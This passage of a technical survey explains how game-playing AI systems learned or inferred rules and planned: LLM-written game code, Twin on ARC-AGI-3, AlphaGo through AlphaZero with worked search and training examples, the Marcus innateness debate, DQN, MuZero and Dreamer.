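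Lehrach and colleagues conclude that neither the generated code nor the real code clearly beat the other at any game. Their figures for backgammon contradict this, as the generated version lost 92 games in one seat and 93 in the other, even though it had reproduced 99.9% of the moves in a separate accuracy test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the method's success on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on random games does not guarantee a program good enough to play with, because random players may hardly ever trigger a rule that matters a great deal in a serious game.

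Five more games had hidden information. For these, Gemini also wrote a function that guessed the hidden part of the game from what a player had seen, and the search used many of these guesses. The system beat or matched Gemini at four of the five and lost at Hand of War, a card game the researchers had invented. Its worst program was for gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 attempts, the program still failed about a fifth of its tests, and it forfeited 94% of its games against search on the real code.

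People still had to supply the English rules, the standard format for the program and the recorded games. The records came from a working version of each game, and in the main tests with hidden information, the records included what the players could not see. If a new game existed only as a rulebook, someone would first have to play it and record what happened.

### Working out the rules by acting

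Genesereth and Björnsson had suggested two harder forms of general game playing. In one, programs would have to infer the rules from examples of play. In the other, programs would get only sensors, controls and a measure of success. Genesereth and Björnsson did not expect much work on this second form soon. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, are close to it. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has four to six possible actions.

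In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for each of these games while playing it. The program has one function that predicts the next grid and another that recognises a completed level. At first, the program predicts that nothing will change. After each real action, the harness compares the prediction with the result and sends any mistake back to the model to fix. It then blocks further actions until the program correctly reproduces the results of every action so far.

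Once it does, a search inside the program looks for a route to the goal. At first the goal is unknown, so the harness looks for reachable positions where something striking happens, such as a colour disappearing. The model turns one of these into a guess about the goal, and the system tests the guess by going there. If the level does not end, the system rules out that position and tries another. In one game, a click changes the colour of a tile. The model added this rule to the program after its first wrong prediction, then correctly guessed that the level would end when the tiles matched a symbol on a card.

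Twin completed 179 of 183 levels and scored 93.3 out of 100. The model Twin uses scored 7.8 when it played directly and 61.1 in an ordinary coding harness without Twin's procedure. On 158 of the completed levels, Twin needed fewer actions than people playing for the first time. But the score does not count thinking time, and Twin processed an average of 224,000 tokens (pieces of text) per action.

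The programs were often incomplete. Skoutnev and colleagues tested the final versions on actions that Twin had not tried from positions it had visited, and the programs predicted the whole grid correctly 70.1% of the time. In one game, the program was right only 9.9% of the time, even though it reproduced 712 of the 713 actions in its record. Some errors were harmless, since one wrong cell in a progress bar counted as a failure. Finding the goal was a more serious problem. Twin's first guess was right on 156 of the 179 completed levels, but a wrong guess could use up many actions. In a game with a hidden countdown, Twin spent 647 of its 701 actions on one level and scored lower than the ordinary harness.

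Other systems also did well on these games, so Twin's strict checking is not the only way to succeed. Prime Agent, which lets a model modify its own harness and does not require a program of the game, scored 78.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Twin needs no written rules, demonstrations or training run for a new game. Twin and MuZero both plan with learned models, but MuZero's is a neural network trained on far more play. People supply Twin with the harness, the grid, the list of actions and a signal when a level ends. The harness also contains their general ideas about what progress looks like. It assumes that the same action in the same visible position always has the same result, which would not be true in a game with dice.

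## AlphaZero and one learning algorithm for three board games

Programs such as CadiaPlayer could start on an unfamiliar game within minutes, but they were weak compared with the best program for any single game. Deep Blue was strong at chess only because people had spent years building knowledge of the game into it. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced AlphaZero, which learned a game from its rules and hours or days of practice against itself. The same algorithm produced a chess player, a shogi player and a Go player, and each beat a leading program at its game.

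### What each version left out

AlphaZero descended from the Go program AlphaGo. At each step, DeepMind removed something that people had supplied.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games by human players | 160,000 | None | None |
| What the network receives in Go | 48 grids of features, including some Go tactics | 17 grids showing recent positions and whose turn it is | The same 17 grids |
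| How the search judges a new position | Value network and a quick simulated game | Network only | Network only |
| Rotations and reflections of the Go board | Used | Used | Not used |
| Games learned | Go | Go | Chess, shogi and Go |

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck at a strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, and experts thought it would take at least another decade for one to match the best professionals.

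As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong players on an internet Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games outside its training data. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a separate value network learned to predict who would win the copy's games. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because the original imitated people, who consider a wider range of promising moves.

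Most of AlphaGo's 48 input grids held information that followed from the rules, such as how many stones a move would capture. Two of the 48 showed whether a move would work in a ladder, a chase that can cross the whole board. AlphaGo's programmers had included a routine that worked this out, so the program did not have to learn it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero. It started with random weights and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

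The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of layer added over 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. For a fairer test, they trained a network of the new design to predict human moves. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the new design but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

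AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change who is winning in Go. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forwards, and AlphaZero did not use the method in any of its three games. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but it used the same settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for reducing the size of weight adjustments during training.

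### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and produces a policy p and a value v:

(p, v) = f<sub>θ</sub>(s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the value runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program uses these outputs in a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Like CadiaPlayer, it counts its tries of each move, N(s, a), and keeps an average, Q(s, a), which here is the average value of the positions it reached. It also stores the policy's probability, P(s, a), and it tries the move with the highest score:

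score = Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √( total tries of all moves in s ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

CadiaPlayer's rule made it try every move at least once, whereas AlphaZero's rule gives a larger bonus to moves with a high policy probability, so the program can skip most of the others. DeepMind's published pseudocode, part of which appears in a computer-chess forum thread called *Alphazero news*, sets the constant C to 1.25 at the start.

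Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has tried them 16 times in total, with these results:

| Move | Policy probability | Tries | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The middle move has the highest score, so the program follows it. It chooses the opponent's reply by the same rule, using values from the opponent's point of view, and arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. AlphaZero then runs its network once, where CadiaPlayer would play random moves to the end of the game. The policy supplies probabilities for the moves in the new position, and the value goes back up the tree.

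If that value is −0.30, the middle move's average falls from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 − 0.30) / 6 = 0.20, and its score drops to 0.42. The left-hand move's score rises to 0.48 because its bonus grows with the total number of tries, so the program tries that move next. During training, AlphaZero does this 800 times before each move. In a match, it plays the move it has tried most often.

### How the network learns from the search

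The training loop has four steps:

1. The network starts with random weights.
2. The program plays games against itself. For each position, it records how often the search tried each move, as a list of probabilities π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. A training program takes 4,096 recorded positions at a time and adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to π and the value closer to z.
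4. The new weights go into the next games, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The quantity that training reduces is called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error in the predicted result. The sum over moves is smallest when the policy matches the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant λ, discourages large weights.

Suppose the search in the example ends with 560 tries of the left-hand move, 200 of the middle and 40 of the right. Then π is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the network's own policy was 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the network valued the position at 0.20 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64. The policy term is 0.774, and it would fall to 0.746 if the network's policy matched π exactly. Training therefore raises the value and shifts the policy towards the left-hand move. Each adjustment is small, since the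 player might lose the next game from a similar position.

The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. As the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better estimates and is stronger. The network also learns to predict the results of finished games, which keeps its position values based on who wins.

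This also explains how two novices can learn chess from each other, which Pell had doubted. Even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so the network first learns to recognise positions that are close to a win. The search can then find moves that lead to those positions, and the network learns to recognise the earlier positions too. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search and picks many of its moves at random in proportion to π.

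### Training times and match results

Silver, Hubert and colleagues give the fullest account of AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018.

| Game | Training time | Overtook | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
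| Go | 13 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were recent computer champions of chess and shogi. Both used alpha-beta search with evaluation functions that people had designed. Stockfish examined 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, but AlphaZero's policy let it focus its search on more promising moves.

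The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals more than five years on one.

DeepMind had first announced AlphaZero with a 100-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad said that a fixed minute per move stopped Stockfish from saving time for critical positions. The match also used a year-old version of Stockfish, with too little memory and a number of parallel search threads that nobody had properly tested. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish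 had the equivalent of a laptop.

The 1,000-game match in the Science paper dealt with most of these complaints. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish could divide its time as it liked. Stockfish had tables of perfect endgame play and 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, according to ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018). It had one gigabyte in the first match, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues. AlphaZero won by 574.5 points to 425.5. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018) adds that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but lost with a thirtieth.

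Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero still won under the better conditions. Nakamura's complaint is harder to settle because Stockfish could not use TPUs, so the two programs could not run on the same hardware. In both matches AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs. ChessBase compares one of these chips to a $1,200 graphics card in performance, so "supercomputer" describes the training hardware much better than the machine used in the matches.

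The Go result is less impressive than it looks. AlphaZero played the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for three days, rather than the one that had trained for 40. AlphaZero also learned from twice as many positions as its opponent in each update of its weights. The match shows that the algorithm could play Go at a very high level without using the game's symmetries. It does not establish the claim in Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* that AlphaZero became the strongest Go player in history.

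### What people still supplied for each game

AlphaZero needed no human games, and its only reward was the result of each game it played. But people had to program the exact rules, which the search used constantly to find the legal moves, produce the next position, and recognise and score a finished game.

People also had to decide how to turn positions and moves into numbers. Silver and colleagues list the encodings in their first paper on AlphaZero.

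| Game | Input to the network | Moves the network can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 11,259 |
| Go | 17 grids of 19 × 19 | 362 |

For chess, the network receives fourteen grids for each of the last eight positions, 112 in all. Twelve of the fourteen show where each player's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king are, and two show whether the position has occurred before. Seven more grids give information such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still possible. The network outputs 73 numbers for each of the 64 squares, one for each way a piece might leave that square. Fifty-six cover the straight and diagonal moves of a queen, eight cover a knight's jumps, and nine cover pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. The program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero.

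The details of this encoding did not matter much. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower, but the players ended up almost equally strong. The amount of random exploration also varied by game, based on the typical number of legal moves, and chess and shogi games that went on too long counted as draws.

Adapting AlphaZero to another game takes far less work than adapting Deep Blue would have. Someone adapting it to draughts would have to write the rules and an encoding, but would not have to know what makes a draughts position good or build a new chip.

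The method had become general, but the new game would still need its own training run, because each player the method produced could play only one game, like Deep Blue. The chess network cannot play Go because its input does not fit a 19-by-19 board, none of its 4,672 possible moves represents placing a stone, and its weights were trained only on chess.

### How much was built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this was an overstatement. He distinguished experience from three kinds of built-in equipment: algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge. A true blank slate would have almost none of these, but DeepMind's programs had all three. They started with the rules, the layout of the board and a tree search.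 Their networks also used convolution, a design that looks for the same local pattern everywhere on the board.

Marcus compares the Go programs with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received the screen, the score and the joystick's possible moves, but had no rules or tree search. He reasons that if the Atari program could not have mastered Go, the Go programs owed part of their strength to what DeepMind had built in. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and did not report that it failed.

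He also doubts that success at these games is much evidence of ability at other tasks. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and a method that works for them may fail at other games, such as those that require negotiation. Even within Go, a person can move to a board of a different size, try to lose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero's Go player could do none of these without further training or programming.

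The Science paper, which appeared almost a year later, uses "tabula rasa" in a narrower sense, to mean learning without human knowledge or data about the particular game. Silver and colleagues offer the algorithm's success at three games as evidence. By this definition, tree search does not count against AlphaZero, because it contains no knowledge of chess or Go. Convolution is also an awkward example for Marcus, because DeepMind used it for chess even though it is less suited to chess than to Go. Go stones mainly affect their neighbours, while a chess queen can cross the board in one move.

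Marcus also says that DeepMind must have used human knowledge when it left Go's symmetries out of the chess program, but AlphaZero didn't use them in Go either. His case is therefore stronger against AlphaGo Zero than against AlphaZero, although he discusses them together. He is right that neither program was a blank slate in the ordinary sense, and the rules and encodings were specific to each game. But this doesn't refute the claim that one algorithm could learn three games without human advice on how to play them well.

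Later work answers parts of the objection. DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without being given the rules, and it also learned Atari games. Marcus had expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier systems. MuZero instead learned a model to use in place of the rules, though it kept the tree search and still trained separately for each game. Google DeepMind also reports that new versions of AlphaZero have found faster algorithms for sorting and for multiplying matrices. Like board games, these tasks have exact rules and results that a computer can score.

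Marcus's complaint that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game does not apply to Twin, which works them out while it plays. But Twin depends on a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Marcus's view that a flexible learner needs a rich starting point. Marcus had listed ten things that AI might need from the start, such as ways of representing objects and causes, and Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who debated him in 2017, replied that none of them had to be built in. Twin also gives LeCun some support, because the language model's starting point came mostly from training rather than from programmers who wrote it by hand.

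## Learning from the screen and planning with a learned model

The Atari program that Marcus compared with DeepMind's Go programs was DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind first described in 2013. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero combined learning from the screen, as DQN did, with a search like AlphaZero's.

### DQN and the Atari benchmark

The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers run a collection of its games on an emulator, software that imitates the console. At each step a program chooses one of up to 18 joystick and button combinations and receives the next picture and any change in the score. The games range from table tennis to boxing and car racing, but a program connects to all of them in the same way, so the collection became a standard test of whether one method could learn many games.

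According to Plaat, most researchers before 2013 thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games. About twenty years earlier, TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by self-play with a small network. But Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that early attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and draughts went less well. Many people concluded that the method worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice took the program into varied positions.

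DQN's network receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single picture can't show which way a ball is moving. It outputs one number for each possible action. This number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the program will collect after taking action a in situation s, with a reward counting about 1% less for each step of delay. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Training then moves the estimate for that action towards a target:

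target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, γ is the discount of 0.99, and the last part is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation, s′. Suppose that in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left and scores a point, and the best estimate on the next screen is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate for moving left. Over many updates, a reward also changes the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

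Neural networks trained with this rule had often been unstable. DQN addressed this mainly by storing the last million frames in a memory. Each update used 32 moments picked at random from the memory, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the network learns little from them. A later version also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, so that they did not shift with every update. To explore, the program began with entirely random actions and reduced their share to 10% over the first million frames.

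The first version of DQN learned seven games. It beat every earlier learning method on six of them and an expert human player on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described a later version that learned 49 games and beat the best earlier methods on 43. On 29 games it scored more than 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played each for the equivalent of 38 days.

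Those results came from 49 separate networks, one for each game. The networks all had the same design, learning procedure and settings. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings through informal trials on five games and kept them unchanged for the other 44, which is good evidence that the method did not need adjusting for each game. They supplied the pictures, the score, the number of possible actions and, where a game had them, the number of lives left. During training, they also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work for games with very different scoring, but it meant that the network could not learn to distinguish large gains from small ones.

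DQN learned the best strategy for Breakout, which is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. It did very badly at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points.

### The three parts of MuZero's model

DQN is model-free, meaning it learns how good each action is without predicting what the action leads to. AlphaZero's search needs such predictions, and it gets them from rules that people programmed. Several groups had tried to learn a model of Atari games by predicting future pictures, but their programs played worse than model-free ones. Searching through predicted pictures is slow, and most of each picture is irrelevant to what to do next.

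*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero. Its model predicts only the reward for an action, the policy and the value, which are the three things its search uses. It doesn't predict screen images. The model consists of three functions, all neural networks.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
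| Representation, h | Recent screens or board positions | A hidden state, s<sup>0</sup> |
| Dynamics, g | A hidden state and an action | A reward and the next hidden state |
| Prediction, f | A hidden state | A policy and a value |

A hidden state is a block of numbers. For Atari, the representation function takes 32 colour frames and the 32 actions that led to them, which is nearly 900,000 numbers, and reduces them to 9,216. Training only requires these to support good predictions of reward, policy and value, so they don't have to describe the screen or even contain enough information to redraw it.

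In a hypothetical maze game, the player can go left, right or up. The representation function turns the recent screens into a hidden state, s<sup>0</sup>, and the search tries going left. The dynamics function takes s<sup>0</sup> and "left" and returns a reward of 1 and a new hidden state, s<sup>1</sup>. The prediction function gives s<sup>1</sup> a value of 12. With the discount of 0.997 that MuZero uses for Atari, the estimate for going left is 1 + 0.997 × 12 ≈ 12.96.

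On its next pass the search goes left again and then up. The dynamics function predicts no reward for going up, and the prediction function gives the resulting state, s<sup>2</sup>, a value of 8. The estimated value of going left on this pass is 1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 8 = 8.95, which lowers the average to 10.96. The search uses no new screens from the real game. After 50 passes in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, the program picks an action, favouring those the search tried most often, and plays it in the real game.

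MuZero's search is close to AlphaZero's. The main difficulty was that AlphaZero's values lie between −1 and 1, while Atari scores can reach the hundreds of thousands, which would make the bonus for rarely tried moves negligible. MuZero therefore rescales its average values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current search tree, so people don't have to enter a maximum score for each game.

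### How the model learns

The program stores the games it plays. Training picks a moment from one of them, gives the representation function the screens up to that moment, and then feeds the dynamics function the next five actions that the program actually took. The model receives no later screens, so the hidden state has to carry forward whatever matters. At each step the three predictions are compared with the record:

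loss = Σ<sub>k</sub> [ ℓ<sup>r</sup>(u<sub>t+k</sub>, r<sup>k</sup>) + ℓ<sup>v</sup>(z<sub>t+k</sub>, v<sup>k</sup>) + ℓ<sup>p</sup>(π<sub>t+k</sub>, p<sup>k</sup>) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0, the starting moment, to k = 5. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction:

- The reward target u is the number of points the program actually scored. Board games leave this part out because they have no points along the way.
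- The value target z is the final result in a board game. In an Atari game it is the discounted points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow.
- The policy target π is the share of tries that the search gave each action when the program reached that point.

The last term discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero. If the program actually went left in the maze game and scored nothing, the reward prediction of 1 was wrong, and training lowers it. Since the three functions train together, correcting this error also changes how the representation function encodes the screen. The encoding therefore tends to keep details that affect the score and lose those that are only decorative.

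### What replaced the rules

AlphaZero's search consulted the rules for three purposes, and MuZero's model took over all of them within the search tree.

1. The rules gave the position after each move. MuZero uses the dynamics function to get the next hidden state.
2. They gave the legal moves. MuZero receives the legal moves for the real position, but nothing forbids an illegal move further down the tree. In noughts and crosses the search could put a cross on an occupied square. It rarely would, because such moves never occur in the games the network trains on, and it soon learns to give them almost no probability.
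3. They showed when a game was over and who had won. MuZero's search can carry on past the end, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result from there.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing without any knowledge of the rules, which is true of its search except for the legal moves at the starting point. But MuZero learned chess by playing a vast number of games on software that people had written to enforce the rules and report the results. People also encoded the boards and moves, much as they had for AlphaZero. For chess, they increased the number of past positions given to the network from eight to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. This choice depended on knowing the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

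### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. For each board game it used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play and 16 for training.

The Atari results cover 57 games, with a separate training run for each. Scores are on the same kind of scale as DQN's, so a program that beats random play by twice as much as the human tester does gets 200%.

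| Program | Type | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Model-free | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Learned model | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | Model-free | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Learned model | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play for each game. MuZero Reanalyze needs only about 38 days, the same amount as DQN, because it searches old game states again with its latest weights. These new searches supply the policy targets for 80% of its updates.

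The median game was River Raid, where MuZero scored 323,417 points, the human tester 17,118 and random play 1,339. MuZero beat the tester on 51 games but lost on six, which the median doesn't show. It scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play at Skiing. A learned model helps little if the program never finds a reward, because the model then has no reward to predict and the search has none to plan towards.

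MuZero scored higher than R2D2, the strongest earlier program, on 42 of the 57 Atari games. Its median score was only about 6% higher, but it trained on roughly half as much play. This was a solid but not dramatic improvement over model-free learning. More importantly, the same method also reached AlphaZero's level at chess and Go, where model-free programs were far weaker than the best programs.

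### How much the planning contributed

In Go, longer searches made MuZero much stronger. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about a tenth of a second, then tested it with up to ten seconds per move. Even with a hundred times the search time used in training, it kept pace with AlphaZero, whose search used the real rules. MuZero's learned model was evidently accurate enough for long searches.

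In Atari, extra search made little difference. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and fell a little. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means it played the move its policy rated highest without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, and also that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

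Search still mattered during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers kept MuZero's network but removed the search and replaced the learning method with an update like DQN's. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, about the same as R2D2's. They also found that training with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, produced a good player, and that more simulations produced a better one. So in this game, search was useful mainly because it provided better training targets.

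Ms. Pac-Man was a favourable choice of game for MuZero, however. The full MuZero scored 243,401 points there, against 42,282 for R2D2. At Q*bert, MuZero scored only 72,276, against 408,850 for R2D2, so the same experiment might have come out differently on that game.

### Later versions of MuZero

The original MuZero assumed that an action always has the same result, and it did not handle hidden information, so backgammon and poker were both out of reach. Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, lists several successors that each dealt with one limitation:

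- Stochastic MuZero added chance events and learned backgammon and the number puzzle 2048.
- Sampled MuZero searches a sample of the possible actions, for tasks with too many to consider.
- Gumbel MuZero changed the search so that it improves the policy even with very few simulations.
- MuZero Unplugged can learn by searching again through games it has already recorded.
- EfficientZero reached above-average human scores on Atari after only two hours of play per game.

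EfficientZero's two hours of play are about as much practice as DQN's human tester had. But Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues point out in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data, which makes it hard to compare with other programs. Researchers have also applied MuZero outside games, for example to video compression.

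### Dreamer and practice in imagination

A program can also use a learned model to produce practice games instead of searching with it before every move. This is how Dreamer works. Hafner and colleagues describe its third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks: a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. It learns in a loop:

1. The actor plays the real game, and the program stores what happens.
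2. The world model trains on the stored play. It compresses each picture into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game continues. It also learns to redraw the picture from the state.
3. Starting from stored moments, the world model and the actor generate imagined sequences of 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward beyond the last step, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out well.
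4. The improved actor returns to the real game.

In the real game, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead. The world model still turns each picture into the compact state that the actor uses, but it predicts future steps only during training, whereas MuZero predicts them whenever it searches for an action.

DreamerV3 was designed mainly to work across tasks with one configuration. A typical obstacle is that a reward may be worth one point in one game and thousands in another. DQN avoided this by counting every gain as 1. DreamerV3 keeps the differences in size, but it predicts rewards and values on a scale whose steps grow exponentially. It also divides returns by their usual spread in the game when that spread is large. With fixed settings, it learned more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. It beat MuZero on the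 57 Atari games, using 200 million frames per game and far less computation. On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than two earlier programs had after a billion. Each training run needed one graphics processor.

However, Luo and colleagues note that DreamerV3 learned a separate model and policy for each task. Hafner and colleagues name a single world model for many domains as a goal for future research.

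DreamerV3 and MuZero also differ in what their models learn. DreamerV3 relies on learning to redraw the screen, which MuZero does not do. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the redrawing task from shaping DreamerV3's compact states, performance fell much more than when they stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping them. A likely reason is that a picture gives the network something to learn at every step, even when the score does not change for minutes. This need not contradict MuZero's results, because MuZero also learns at every step from its search, and DreamerV3 has no search.

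### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game of exploring and building in randomly generated, practically endless worlds made of blocks. The game does not set a goal, so researchers have often tested programs on finding a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then do the same with iron.

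DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-made series of lessons. Every copy that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. People still supplied a reward for each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond. The program also played a version of the game with blocks that were easier to break, because a program that picks actions partly at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break a block normally.

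Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Such training would be useful for robots, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises.

Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from the actions. It then learned to copy the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks that the researchers had marked in the recordings, such as collecting wood. Finally, it practised those tasks inside its world model by reinforcement learning. In tests, a fixed sequence of task prompts led it from one item to the next.

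Over 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, an iron pickaxe in 29% and got a diamond in seven games (0.7%). A version of Google's Gemma 3, which had been pretrained broadly on text and images, learned from the same recordings by behaviour cloning and made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games. VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that learned by copying 270,000 hours of online video, usually got no further than sticks. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest items, and it also made Dreamer 4 faster than the versions that only copied people.

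A person also played inside several world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, such as building a small wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

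### Errors in the imagined game

A policy that practises in a learned model may get better at exploiting the model's mistakes rather than at playing the game. If the model wrongly gives a reward for walking into a wall, the policy will learn to walk into walls. DreamerV3 can correct this because it keeps returning to the real game, where walking into a wall earns no reward. Dreamer 4 could not play the real game during training, so its training kept the policy close to the behaviour it had copied from people.

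An experiment by Kieto (2026), which Luo and colleagues describe, shows how badly such training can fail. The game was a battle between two teams of heroes, and the world model was first trained on 2,000 real games. A policy trained only in the model won none of its real games against the game's built-in program. When Kieto also retrained the model on the policy's own games and used real games to select the policy, it won 70% from one side of the map. However, that side had a large advantage, because the built-in program won all 300 games from there when it played itself. Runs without the real-game check all collapsed, and no measurement inside the model revealed the collapse.

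It is also hard to tell from a model's pictures whether the model is good enough. Liu and Tang (2026), whose work Luo and colleagues also report, found that world models for Atari drew the moments when a player earns a reward or the game ends about as well as any others. But replacing those moments and the steps next to them with what really happened in the game removed a median of 70% of the error in the predicted total reward. Replacing the same number of the worst-drawn moments helped less than replacing moments at random.

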